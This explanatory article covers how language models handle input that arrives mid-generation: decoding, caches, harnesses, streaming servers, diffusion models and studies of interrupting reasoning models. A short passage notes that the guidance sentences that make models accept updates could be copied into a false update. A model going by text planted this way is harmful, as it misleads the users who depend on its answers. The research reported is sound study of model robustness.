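# Whether language models can take in new input while producing output, and what this changes for AI agents

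## How a language model reads and writes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on one, and so do agents, which are programs that use a model to work through a task by searching the web, running code or editing files. Most of these systems work in turns. A person sends a message, the model writes a reply, and nothing new reaches the model until the reply ends or somebody stops it. Some newer systems don't take turns. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time and can pass harder questions to a text model.

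Turn-taking could result from how a language model produces text, or from the formats and software people have built around the model. Determining which requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### One token at a time

Before a language model processes text, a separate piece of software called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The tokenizer replaces each token with a number from a fixed list called the vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Most of these represent fragments of text, but a few mark things such as the beginning or end of a message.

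The network takes a sequence of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely that token is to come next. One such run is called a forward pass. The surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token (either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. This loop is called autoregressive generation. The tokens the network can draw on at a given step are its context.

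Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, write the process as a product:

p(y) = ∏ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to T

Here y is a text of T tokens, yₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given". The probability of the whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. For example, if a model gives "4" a probability of 0.9 after "2 + 2 =", and a full stop a probability of 0.8 after "2 + 2 = 4", the probability of it continuing "2 + 2 =" with "4." is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

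In practice there is nearly always a prompt, some text that the model did not write. *PrefillShare* (2026) adds it to the formula as X:

P(Y | X) = ∏ P(yₜ | X, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The model predicts only the tokens of the output Y. Each factor is conditioned on the prompt X, so each new token depends on the whole prompt and on the output so far. In this version, the prompt is complete before the model produces its first output token, as is usual in chat systems.

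Some language models don't generate text this way. Masked models such as BERT, mentioned in course notes from Calvin University, learn to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides. These models are less suited to writing, and most modern text generators are autoregressive.

### Prefill, decode and the stored state

The network does not have to process the entire text again for every new token, because of how attention works. If it did, long conversations would be very slow. Attention is the part of the network that lets one token draw on others. For each token, the network computes two lists of numbers in every layer, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones and mixes in their values according to how well they match. In the models relevant here, attention is causal, which means that a token can draw on earlier tokens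 but not on later ones. Adding text at the end therefore does not change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software can keep them in memory, in a store called the key-value cache.

The cache splits the work into two phases. In prefill, the network processes tokens that come from outside, in the request. The network doesn't need to sample these tokens, but, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains, it must still compute their keys and values so that later tokens can use them. Because all the prompt tokens are known, it can process them all at once or one chunk at a time. Prefill ends by producing the first output token. In decode, the network produces the remaining tokens one by one. Each pass processes only the most recent token and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache.

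According to *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026), arithmetic speed typically limits prefill, while memory speed limits decode, because each decode step has to load the model's weights and the cache to produce a single token. The wait before the first token, called the "time to first token", is mostly spent on prefill.

As *PrefillShare* describes, the cache has n entries after a prompt of n tokens, and each decode pass adds one. When output token number t appears, the cache has n + t − 1 entries, one fewer than the text has tokens, because the software has picked the newest token but the network has not yet processed it.

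The stored state can also be kept after a request ends. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers, reuses it. vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and computes a fingerprint for each full block from its tokens and the previous block's fingerprint. If a new request begins with blocks that the server has recently processed, the server reuses their keys and values and runs prefill only on the rest. Because the match has to begin at the first token, adding to the end of a conversation takes little extra computation, but after a change near the beginning the server has to recompute everything that follows.

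### A conversation as one sequence

The basic process of reading and writing text has no turns. After its first training, on a huge body of text, a model continues whatever it receives, so it may well follow a question with another question. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on text in the form of a conversation. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many public models, stresses that the chat is still a sequence of tokens. A template converts the list of messages into that sequence and inserts special tokens to show who is speaking and where a message ends. The choice of special tokens is a convention, and Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different ones even though they come from the same base model.

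The template usually ends with the tokens that begin the assistant's message. Without them, according to the guide, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The model itself generates the token that marks the end of the reply. This token has a probability like any other, and the software checks for it. The turn ends when the software stops running forward passes. According to Gordic, vLLM stops when the model has produced an end token or another token from a list of stop tokens, when the output contains a specified string, or when the text has reached its maximum length.

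Developers later fitted other kinds of text into the same sequence, such as the reasoning trace, in which a model works on a problem before it answers. The harmony format for the gpt-oss models (OpenAI, 2025) labels each message from the assistant with a channel: "analysis" for the trace, "final" for the answer to the user, and "commentary" for most tool calls. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* shows that Qwen3 instead puts the trace in the same message as the answer, between a pair of "think" tags. In both formats the answer comes after the trace.

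Tool calls were introduced in a similar way. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model of 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools in the middle of a sentence. They had the model propose calls at many points in ordinary text, ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those calls inserted. One of their examples is a sentence about 400 out of 1,400 participants passing a test. Before giving the percentage, the model writes a calculator call with 400 / 1400, followed by an arrow. At the arrow, the software interrupts decoding, runs the calculator, and inserts 0.29 and a closing token. Decoding then resumes, and the model writes "29%".

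Current chat formats put the call at the end of a message instead. In the harmony format, the model writes the name of a function and its inputs, followed by a special token that marks the call and signals that generation should stop. The software runs the function, adds the result as a message with the tool role, opens a new assistant message and starts the model again, with the earlier reasoning trace still in the context.

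### The harness

The software that does all this around an agent is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the tools, a note on which files the agent may change, the current folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. If the model returns a tool call, such as one to list the files in a folder, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user and no further tool call. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes tool-using models in general the same way.

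To the user, the whole loop is one turn, although it may contain hundreds of tool calls. Each query includes the full history, and the harness keeps the old prompt unchanged at the start of the new one so that the server can reuse its cache. For example, if the user switches to another folder halfway through a conversation, Codex adds a new message at the end instead of editing the earlier one about the folder. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together, so the harness replaces the history with a shorter version when it passes a threshold. The harness and the server control what enters the context and when.

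### Where new input can arrive

Ordinary chat with a language model is half-duplex, the communications engineering term for a channel that carries messages both ways, but only one way at a time. A walkie-talkie works like this because pressing the button to talk switches off the receiver. A telephone is full-duplex, so both callers can speak and hear each other at once.

The terms describe what passes between two parties, not what happens inside either one. Goedecke points out that a language model is always doing either prefill or decode, even in a voice system that counts as full-duplex. Such a system can switch between the two in very short slices, which last 200 milliseconds in the design that Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* presents. Some cordless phones similarly alternate between sending and receiving on a single radio frequency.

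A very short exchange is enough to show the points at which new input can reach a model as it works. In an example from OpenAI's guide to harmony, the user asks "What is 2 + 2?", and the guide prints the model's output as a list of 36 token numbers. The prompt is 14 tokens with the same tokenizer, so the sequence is 50 tokens long, leaving out the system message that would normally come first.

| Position | Tokens | Where they come from |
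|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | The question (8 tokens), with markers and labels for the user's message and for the start of the assistant's | The software supplies them; one prefill pass processes them all |
| 15–17 | A marker, the label "analysis", a marker | The model, one token per pass |
| 18–35 | User asks: "What is 2 + 2?" Simple arithmetic. Provide answer. | The model: the reasoning trace |
| 36–41 | A marker that ends the trace, then markers and labels for a "final" message | The model |
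| 42–49 | 2 + 2 = 4. | The model: the visible answer |
| 50 | A marker that ends the reply | The model; the software stops here |

The prefill pass also produces the token at position 15, and 35 decode passes produce the other 35 tokens. The user sees eight of the model's 36 tokens. Suppose the user notices a mistake and sends "Sorry, I meant 2 + 3" just as the network is computing the "4" at position 48.

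The correction cannot affect that forward pass, because the result depends only on the tokens the pass started with. Gordic's account of vLLM describes the same limit in the server, which works in steps. In each step, the server selects what to process, runs the network, then records the new tokens and checks whether to stop. A request that arrives during a step can be selected only after that step ends, typically a small fraction of a second later.

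After the model has produced the token at position 48, and before the pass for position 49 begins, software could append the correction, run a short prefill on it and let the model continue with the correction in its context. In *Toolformer*, software inserted the calculator's result at such a point. Servers did not generally offer this for a user's input. The developers of vLLM write that a request traditionally had to be complete before processing could start, and that their engine now accepts further input for a sequence already in progress while keeping the cached state. When new input arrives, the engine drops the last token it sampled, which has no entry in the cache yet. In the example, the engine would drop the "4", and the correction would follow the "=" and the space after it.

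The vLLM developers add that a model needs causal attention and suitable training to work well with streaming input. The chat format complicates this further, because the assistant's message is still open at position 48 and harmony has no standard way to insert a user's words into it. Su and colleagues describe a chat model as "blocked" most of the time, and they change the format to give each role a parallel stream.

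The format does have a place for the correction between two turns. After position 50, the software adds it as a new user message, opens another assistant message and starts the model again. OpenAI tells developers to remove the old reasoning trace at this point, so the stored state remains valid only up to where the trace began. The software can also add a message between a tool call and the next query to the model, but in that case the trace stays. If the question had been about the weather in San Francisco, the model would have stopped after calling a weather function, and the harness could have added a waiting user message along with the forecast.

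In the arithmetic example, the user waits for three tokens before the turn ends: the "4", the full stop and the end marker. An agent's user may have to wait for a long reasoning trace to finish or a slow command to return.

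## The argument that a model cannot take in new information mid-output

Given how a language model generates text, it can seem that nothing could possibly reach it in the middle of a reply. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Each token depends only on the tokens before it.
2. The input is complete when generation begins and does not change afterwards.
3. The model cannot take back anything it has written.
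4. So the model is blind while it writes, and nothing that happens in the meantime can affect the output.

People who accept the conclusion disagree about its cause. Su and colleagues blame the message format. They write that an agent built on a chat model "cannot react to new information while writing" because each message has to end before another can start, and they consider this requirement an unnecessary leftover from early chat models. Thinking Machines also blames the turn-based interface, and writes that a model's "perception freezes" until it finishes or someone interrupts it. A side note limits this claim to commercial general-purpose frontier models and lists some exceptions, including the speech model Moshi. Both groups were introducing a replacement for turn-taking, so they had some reason to describe it unfavorably, but neither thinks language models can only work that way.

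Some popular sceptics make this argument. *Is your "AI Assistant" smarter than an Orangutan?*, an anonymous post by an engineer on the forum The Motte, describes language models as "largely static objects" that can neither take in new information nor discard old. The post defines intelligence as the ability to perceive a change and react to it.

This argument confuses the model's weights with its context. The weights, the numbers that training produces, stay the same while people use a model, but the context grows with every token. The post itself accepts that any perceiving has to happen within the context window, which is where every user message arrives. If a second message can change what the model writes, the model is not static in the sense the argument requires. The remaining question is whether new information can enter the context during a reply or only between replies.

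### Earlier tokens can come from outside

It is true that each token depends only on earlier ones, at least in autoregressive models. But the formula for this contains nothing about who wrote the earlier tokens. Suppose a model has produced t tokens after a prompt X, and the software then appends m tokens of its own, c₁ to cₘ. The probability of the model's next token is now

P(yₜ₊₁ | X, y₁ … yₜ, c₁ … cₘ)

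Once tokens are appended, they are earlier tokens for everything that follows. The premise therefore doesn't support the conclusion and, if anything, explains why insertion works. It would follow that a model can't take in new information mid-output only if nothing but the model could add tokens after generation starts. Toolformer was already a counterexample in 2023, because its calculator inserted results in the middle of a sentence.

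*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) turns the same idea into a procedure for experiments. Let a model's full reasoning trace have T tokens. The experimenters stop the model after a fraction X of the trace, insert some interruption tokens i, and let the model continue from the question, the partial trace and the insertion. With T = 1,000 and X = 0.3, for example, the model continues from its first 300 tokens plus whatever they added. They then measure

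Aᵢ(X) = Pr[a′ = a* | X, i]

which is the probability that the new final answer a′ matches the correct answer a*. This keeps two things apart that the argument treats as one. A model can receive an update and still answer the old question.

Even models without chat training respond to inserted text. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), base models wrote with no task while software reduced their literal repetition and inserted a sentence on a new subject every few hundred tokens. Judges found passages that contained none of the inserted words more surprising and somewhat more connected. Inserting only a boundary had no effect, so the effect came from the content of the new sentences.

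The best evidence on whether a model can use helpful information that arrives mid-output comes from *Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite each problem in the MATH-500 mathematics set as two parts, with the second supplying something missing from the first or correcting a mistake in it. They checked that the first part alone was not enough to solve the problem. Each model began working on the first part. After a set number of decoding steps, software inserted the second part at a paragraph break, and the model continued without recomputing the text so far. The models had not been trained for this, but when the second part arrived early, they were nearly as accurate as when they had the whole problem from the start.

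Accuracy fell as the second part arrived later, and it fell further on another set of 103 problems that came in five or six parts on average. Some of the drop may be due to the set-up, in which a part due after the model had finished never reached it. The software also put each new part into the prompt as well as the reasoning and the reply, so it was available to later tokens in the place where a question normally stands. This favors the models more than adding a line at the end would. Still, these were ordinary models, and they used information they did not have when they started writing.

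### Who decides when the input is complete

Waiting for the complete input before generating is a design choice in chat products rather than a limit of the language model. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A Full-duplex Speech Dialogue Scheme Based On Large Language Model*, noted that a typical chat model does not "allow input while generating responses", and got around this without changing the network. Their system represents a conversation as a single sequence of tokens that both sides extend. A speech recogniser processes audio in 640-millisecond slices and appends the transcribed words to the sequence, even while the system is speaking. Through next-token prediction, the model generates its replies and can also produce one of four control tokens: keep speaking, stop and listen, keep listening, or start speaking.

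The model needed little training. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,500 transcripts with interruptions, background noise and changes of subject, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them for 20 steps. In simulated conversations, the system responded properly to 96.7% of the user's interruptions. GPT-4 also wrote those interruptions, so real users might well be harder to handle.

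The server's limit was a matter of software too, and the developers of vLLM have since removed it from their engine.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Turn-taking doesn't allow some interactions, such as rock-paper-scissors. Both players have to show their moves at the same moment, because a player who sees the other's move first can always win. In a chat, somebody has to send the first message, so the other player can see that move before choosing.

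In *The Rock Paper Scissors eval*, a blog post on chat models from around the start of 2025, the user tells the model to start. The model announces rock, the user answers paper, and this goes on until the user asks the model why it never wins. Several models replied that the game is pure chance. Claude 3.6 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview saw the problem once the user told them that they could never win, and both then offered to play with simultaneous moves, which they could not do in the chat.

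Su and colleagues call the game "impossible to implement fairly" with messages, and add that even current frontier models struggle to notice this, though the online posts they cite as evidence are from 2023 and 2024. "Impossible" is slightly too strong, because outside software can collect both moves before it reveals either. *Playing games with Large language models* (2025) used such software to let copies of GPT-4o mini play each other both simultaneously and in sequence. The simultaneous game was fair, but repeated play settled into stalemate. Two players without a referee can also use a cryptographic commitment. The first player sends a hash of its move combined with a secret random string, waits for the other's move, and then reveals its move and the string so that the other can check them against the hash. A model with a code tool could do this. The claim does hold when the players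 have only plain messages.

Su and colleagues propose a format in which the conversation is a table with a column for each party, and each forward pass fills in one row. In a game of rock-paper-scissors, the model counts "rock", "paper", "scissors", "shoot" down its column and shows its move in the next row. Its output in each row can depend only on the rows above, so it cannot see a move that the user makes in the same row. The user can still cheat by moving one row late, after seeing the model's move.

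Taking turns only delays a correction until the current turn ends, but it spoils rock-paper-scissors, where both players have to move at the same time.

### A correction after 300 tokens

To estimate how late a correction would be, suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, so that each forward pass takes 20 milliseconds. A user has asked for a dinner menu with recipes. After the model has written 300 tokens, including an almond tart, the user sends a 12-token correction to say that one of the guests is allergic to nuts.

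Token 300 appears 6.00 seconds after the model starts writing, and the next pass begins at once. The correction reaches the server at 6.01 seconds, during that pass, so the token produced at 6.02 seconds doesn't reflect it. If the server accepts input mid-reply, as vLLM can, it drops that token and runs a prefill pass on the correction. The correction's 12 tokens easily fit into one pass, which takes about 20 milliseconds. That is hardly longer than a decode step, because loading the weights takes most of the time in both. At 6.04 seconds, 30 milliseconds after the correction arrived, the model produces the first token that can reflect the allergy.

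Now suppose the server holds the correction until the turn ends, and the full reply is 1,000 tokens long. The reply ends at 20 seconds, so the correction has waited 14 seconds, and the model has written another 700 tokens that don't account for what the guest can't eat. The user could shorten the wait by pressing a stop button and sending the correction as a new message. Apart from the time it takes to find the button, this would stop the uncorrected text about as early as an insertion would, but the model would then begin a new reply instead of continuing the old one.

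| What the software does | First token that can reflect the correction | Tokens of the reply written without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts it into the open reply | About 6.04 seconds | 300, plus one that the server drops |
| Holds it until the reply ends | Just after 20 seconds | 1,000 |

Neither route removes the first 300 tokens, and their stored keys and values stay unchanged. Each new token therefore depends on both the 12 tokens about an allergy and the 300 tokens about a menu that includes almonds. The user may also have read the menu already, so the model can't just continue with a different dessert. It has to write a correction such as "leave out the almond tart".

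The numbers are different for speech, because 300 tokens of English is roughly 225 words, which take about a minute and a half to say aloud. After six seconds of writing at full speed, most of what a model has written for a voice to speak is therefore still unsaid. Software could delete the unsaid part before the model continues. In Wang and colleagues' system, the model instead normally waits until the voice has spoken each token before producing the next, so very little text is waiting when a caller interrupts.

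### The pull of text already written

The premise that a model cannot take back what it has written is partly true. Ordinary decoding only adds to the end of the output, but the surrounding software could delete the dinner reply from the line about the tart onward and run the model again from there with the allergy in its context. Rewriting the rest would take extra time. Software cannot take back a sentence that the user has read, or an email that an agent has sent based on it.

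A model can also correct itself in later text by writing that an earlier step was wrong and continuing from the corrected version. But the wrong step remains in the context, and models tend to follow what is there. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven models with public weights answered multiple-choice science questions after a conversation that already contained wrong answers, either from the user or in the assistant's own earlier messages. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated a mistake from the context. Each question had four options, so a model choosing at random among the three wrong ones would repeat a single suggested mistake about a third of the time, though more often if the conversation contained several different ones. The experimenters had drawn the mistakes at random from the available options, so these were not simply errors that the models were inclined to make anyway.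 The models also became more confident after seeing answers in the context, including incorrect ones.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar effect in long tasks and calls it self-conditioning. A model makes more errors when it can see its own earlier ones. At each turn, the model looked up numbers in a dictionary and added them to a running sum, a task chosen because it requires accuracy but no planning. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully fix the problem. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped a lot, but this works only when the older turns contain nothing the model still needs. That is true of a running sum, where the latest total is enough to continue, but usually not of a half-written program.

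*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which reviews the running-sum experiments and adds its own, reports that larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but that letting models reason before answering removed it. Reasoning may therefore keep a model from being swayed by its earlier text. It is less clear how far this helps when a correction arrives mid-output, because the outdated text may then be the reasoning itself.

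*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* also found that new text in the context can disturb work that was going well. Its models kept a counter, which they wrote down and read back at every step, while the experimenters inserted blocks of text between steps. The insertions disrupted the counter far more than they did the small piece of processing that each step required. This risk of disruption is one reason not to pass every stray message to a model the instant it arrives.

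### Models that revise a whole draft

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions, or masks, and fills them in over several passes, many at a time, instead of writing from left to right. Cao (2026), in *Continuous Interaction Diffusion*, explains that an autoregressive model can only extend its text, so a search result that arrives late can shape only what comes after it. A diffusion model is still working on its whole draft, so the result could change several parts at once, including parts near the beginning. In the dinner example, the almond tart could become a lemon tart.

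Whether this happens depends on the rules for filling in the blanks. In the simplest design, according to *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026), a token "becomes fixed and cannot be revised" once the model has filled it in. Such a model can fill in the blanks in any order, but it needs an added mechanism to revise them.

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, added it to a model with 100 billion parameters. At every step the model computes its preferred token v for each position i, with a probability p, and compares that probability with one of two thresholds:

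- if position i is blank, fill in v when p > τ_mask
- if position i already has a different token, replace it with v when p > τ_edit

They wanted to make generation faster, not to let the model take in new information. With a low first threshold, the model drafts quickly but makes more mistakes, which the second rule then corrects. They also report that mistakes harm diffusion models more than autoregressive ones. A diffusion model fills in many positions in parallel, so its choice for one position can't take into account what it is about to put in the others. Once errors appear, the model becomes less confident and slows down. Text already written evidently influences the rest of the output even when a model doesn't write from left to right.

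LLaDA2.1 also works through a long text in blocks. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes a standard loop in which the model edits a block until no blanks or pending changes are left, then freezes it as context for the next. The premise that nothing can be taken back therefore still applies to finished blocks. If a correction came in while the model was working on its second block, the first would stay as it was. However, Bie and colleagues offer an optional mode that revisits earlier blocks in light of newer ones, which improved benchmark scores but made generation somewhat slower. So the premise need not hold for a diffusion model if its decoder allows edits across blocks and the software lets new information in while the draft is open.

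Agents built on diffusion models have mostly not used this. *DiffuPlan* (2026) observes that they revise text within a single generation, while the record of the agent's actions and observations "remains append-only", and it proposes letting an agent rewrite a plan from an earlier turn when new evidence comes in. Cao's design would go further by feeding search results into a draft while the model is still revising it. Outside facts would sit in a separate channel that the model can read but not alter, so that revision could not corrupt them. Cao's paper describes the architecture and a plan for testing it, but has no experiments yet.

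Diffusion models are also fast, and their speed may currently help users more than their ability to revise. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a version of Google's Gemma 4 that refines blocks of 256 tokens and produces roughly 1,500 tokens a second on a single graphics processor. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports 1,068 tokens a second for Mercury 3, a commercial model already used for customer support by voice and chat. At those speeds, 300 tokens take between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. Nobody can type a correction in that time, so for short replies it hardly matters whether a model can take in new input mid-output. It still matters when an agent writes tens of thousands of tokens or waits ten minutes for a program to finish.

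### What is left of the argument

New input cannot enter a forward pass that has already begun, which is a limit of the computation itself. In the dinner example, each pass lasts 20 milliseconds, and even much slower models would take in a correction sooner than most people do.

Training is a bigger obstacle. Most written text is a finished version, with the interruptions and second thoughts removed. Su and colleagues found natural examples of simultaneous exchange so scarce that they had language models generate them, and they acknowledge that their own models are small and were trained on very little such data. The vLLM developers' view that streaming input requires suitable training seems to conflict with the results of Yakushev and colleagues, whose models had no such training. The two groups are probably describing different tasks. Live transcription, the main example for vLLM, requires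 the right output for each fragment of sound almost as soon as it arrives. Yakushev and colleagues inserted a few complete sentences at paragraph breaks, which is much closer to the ordinary text that chat models are trained on.

The remaining obstacle is commercial. Voice products that listen while they speak are now on sale, but a typical text interface still takes a finished list of messages and returns a finished reply, and accepts nothing in between. Developers who run an open model on their own server can insert the correction about the nut allergy after token 300, but customers of a text interface like this have to cancel the reply or wait for it to end, even if the model could have used the correction straight away.

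## Stopping a model, updating it, and whether it heeds the update

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* distinguishes between hard interrupts, soft interrupts and updates, all of which insert text into an unfinished reply. In the dinner example, the host would use a hard interrupt if the shop was about to close and they needed whatever the model had right now. They would use a soft interrupt if they were short of time but happy to let the model finish thinking, and an update if they had just heard about the nut allergy.

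Software can carry out a hard interrupt by itself, by writing the token that closes the reasoning trace, regardless of what the model would have written next. A soft interrupt or an update only adds text to the context. The text arrives within milliseconds, but the model may still continue with its old plan. A model can therefore receive new information without using it, and it is much harder to determine whether the model used the information than whether it received it.

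### Partial answers

Ideally, a system would respond to a hard interrupt like what computer scientists call an anytime algorithm, which has an answer ready whenever it is stopped and improves that answer the longer it runs. Dean and Boddy wrote about such algorithms in 1988, in work on planning under time limits. For example, a program that plans delivery routes can start with any route that visits every address, then keep each change that makes the route shorter. The route may be poor after a second and quite good after a minute, but the driver can use either. Many other procedures produce nothing usable if they are stopped halfway, just as half a proof may not support any conclusion.

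To test whether reasoning models are anytime algorithms, the experimenters stopped each model partway through its trace, inserted some text and let it continue to its answer. They made the cuts at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the length of the model's uninterrupted trace. If the models were anytime algorithms, the accuracy Aᵢ(X) would never fall as the cut point X moved later. The experimenters also counted the tokens each model wrote after the cut, because an interrupt that leads to a very long answer saves no time.

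The questions came from three mathematics sets of increasing difficulty (GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025) and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A LiveCodeBench problem takes gpt-oss more than six minutes on average, long enough for a user to want to step in. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral-Small-1.2. Further runs used gpt-oss-120b, two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Nemotron-3-Nano. Anyone can download these models, which mattered because the experimenters had to cut and edit the traces.

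Under hard interrupts, the models came close to the ideal. The later they were stopped, the more often they answered correctly. There were a few exceptions with Magistral, which did slightly better on some tasks when stopped late than when allowed to finish.

But after an early cut on the harder tasks, the models sometimes kept reasoning inside the answer, which made some answers up to ten times as long as usual. The paper calls this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, the models reasoned in code comments. One program contains a few dozen lines of code and far more lines of comments, in which the model proposes a condition, tests it on an example, rejects it and tries again. Leakage makes the models look more like anytime algorithms than they are, because the accuracy recorded for a cut at 10% includes reasoning done after the cut.

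The experimenters could limit leakage by also writing the start of the model's answer, for example by opening the box for a mathematical result. This made answers in mathematics shorter and more often wrong, but changed little in programming. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tried, sometimes gave its answer before doing the work. Asked for a woman's age, it put 12 in the box, then worked through the problem step by step and reached the correct answer, 24, a few lines later.

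### Being told to hurry

In the soft interrupt, the experimenters added a few sentences to the trace in the model's own voice, saying that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible and that the model would finish promptly. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b then wrote less, while the length of Magistral's output hardly changed. When the request came at 90% of the trace, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they used tokens on the request itself.

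Asking a model to hurry barely lowered accuracy on easy problems, but lowered it by up to 30% on AIME and programming problems. Most of this loss came from runs in which the model ended its reasoning almost immediately. The paper calls this panic and defines it as using less than 1% of the remaining context. With the cut at 30%, panic accounted for over 90% of the errors added by the request to hurry. On AIME problems, gpt-oss-20b panicked in 27% of runs when the request came at the first cut point and in 5% when it came at the last. The larger gpt-oss-120b had a higher panic rate than gpt-oss-20b (52.8% against 30.7%).

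An interrupt can lead to a wrong answer even when the model loses only the chance to check its work. In one problem, gpt-oss had to find the chance that a lottery player has won the grand prize, given that she has won some prize. Before the interrupt, it had found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize. Only one of these wins the grand prize, so the chance is 1/115. The model ended its reasoning and repeated the count correctly in its answer, but then incorrectly simplified the fraction to 1/105.

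The wording of the inserted text may explain some of the panic. The model appears to have just written that it will deliver the solution "without delay", so stopping its reasoning there is consistent with the text. A request that gives the model a deadline, such as two more minutes, might do less harm. Making the reasoning brief from the start did not help. When the experimenters had Qwen3-8B reason in short notes throughout, its panic rate on AIME rose from 3.8% to 13.1%.

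### Being told that the problem has changed

To test whether a model heeds an update, the experimenters needed problems whose answers depend on it. They had GPT-5 alter existing problems and write a correction for each that restored the original, then checked every pair themselves. In one original, ten students from each of grades 4 to 7 try an escape room, eight at a time, for 45 minutes per group. That makes 40 students in five groups, or 225 minutes. The altered version has twelve students per grade and six per group, which makes eight groups and 360 minutes. The model starts on the altered version and receives the correction while it is reasoning, so if it ignores the correction, it answers 360 instead of 225.

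The corrected problems are public, so a model could have remembered the answers. The experimenters ruled this out by giving the models the altered problems without the correction. Almost none of the models' answers matched the original answers.

Late updates lowered accuracy by up to 60%, even though the system prompt told the models that updates might come and asked them to take these into account. In many failed runs, the model mentioned the correction but disputed it. In a programming problem about a jury that scores bands, for example, the correction changed the lowest score from 0 to 1. The model quoted the correction, noted that the problem statement gave a different range, and switched back and forth between the two. The paper calls this self-doubt, though the doubt is mostly about the update. With the cut at 30%, self-doubt appeared in roughly 80% of the update errors. It was more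 common in mathematics than in programming, and gpt-oss showed little of it.

GPT-5 looked for signs of doubt in the failed runs, so the 80% figure doesn't show how often models doubted an update and then used it correctly. Doubt can also help. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut the traces of nine open models at the same five points and inserted material that didn't belong, including false mathematical facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered and reached the right answer, usually by writing something like "Wait", noticing that the passage was wrong or irrelevant, and returning to the problem. Expressions of doubt rose sharply after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. They were slightly more common in successful runs.

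The models took longer to reason as they recovered, and irrelevant text more than tripled the length of their reasoning on average. When von Recum and colleagues instead had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, the models expressed doubt about half as often as usual, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change.

A genuine update looks a lot like a false fact inserted into a model's text, because both contradict the problem as stated and appear in the middle of text the model otherwise wrote. Reasoning models may therefore reject updates because of the same tendency that protects them from false facts, which would make the problem hard to fix. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a similar conflict in ordinary chat, where training a model not to give up a correct answer when a user objects can make it less likely to give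 up a wrong one when the user supplies evidence.

To reduce the loss of accuracy, the experimenters added a few more sentences in the model's voice, stating that the update comes from the user, that the model has verified this, and that it now needs to revise its reasoning. On GSM8K and MATH-500, this "prompt guidance" eliminated the loss, and a paraphrase worked equally well. On AIME and programming problems, some loss remained, and Qwen3-8B was still particularly fragile in programming. The smallest models gained less, and Qwen3-1.7B still lost up to 75% of its accuracy, even on easy problems.

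Doubt about the update therefore seems to explain most of the trouble on easy problems but only part of it on hard ones. Even on the easy ones, the guidance combines an assurance that the update can be trusted with an instruction to start revising, and either could be what helps. The model also has not verified the update, and anyone who inserts a false one can add the same sentences.

Where guidance works, continuing after an update takes less reasoning than starting again. With guidance, gpt-oss-20b was about equally accurate on programming problems wherever in its reasoning the update came, and its total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the usual length. Restarting after an update at 90% would bring the total to about 190%, because the model would write a full new trace on top of the 90% it had already written.

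Commercial models are mostly missing from these results because their interfaces don't let customers edit a reasoning trace. To approximate the test on GPT-5.4-Mini, the experimenters turned off its built-in reasoning and had it write its thinking in the visible answer, which they could cut short. Leakage, panic and self-doubt all appeared. But this set-up makes the model much weaker than normal, so the results are weak evidence of how GPT-5.4-Mini would handle an update to its real reasoning, and weaker evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would.

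### Interrupting a voice

Anyone can test a commercial voice model by talking over it, and *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four this way. Its software holds a conversation with the voice model about something like travel plans or interview practice. One language model plans the conversation, another writes the user's lines, and a cloned human voice speaks them. From the second exchange on, the software waits until the voice model has been talking for a fixed time, then plays an interruption that adds relevant information, such as a smaller budget. Human reviewers wrote a list of requirements for each conversation, and a model passed only if its reply after the interruption met every one.

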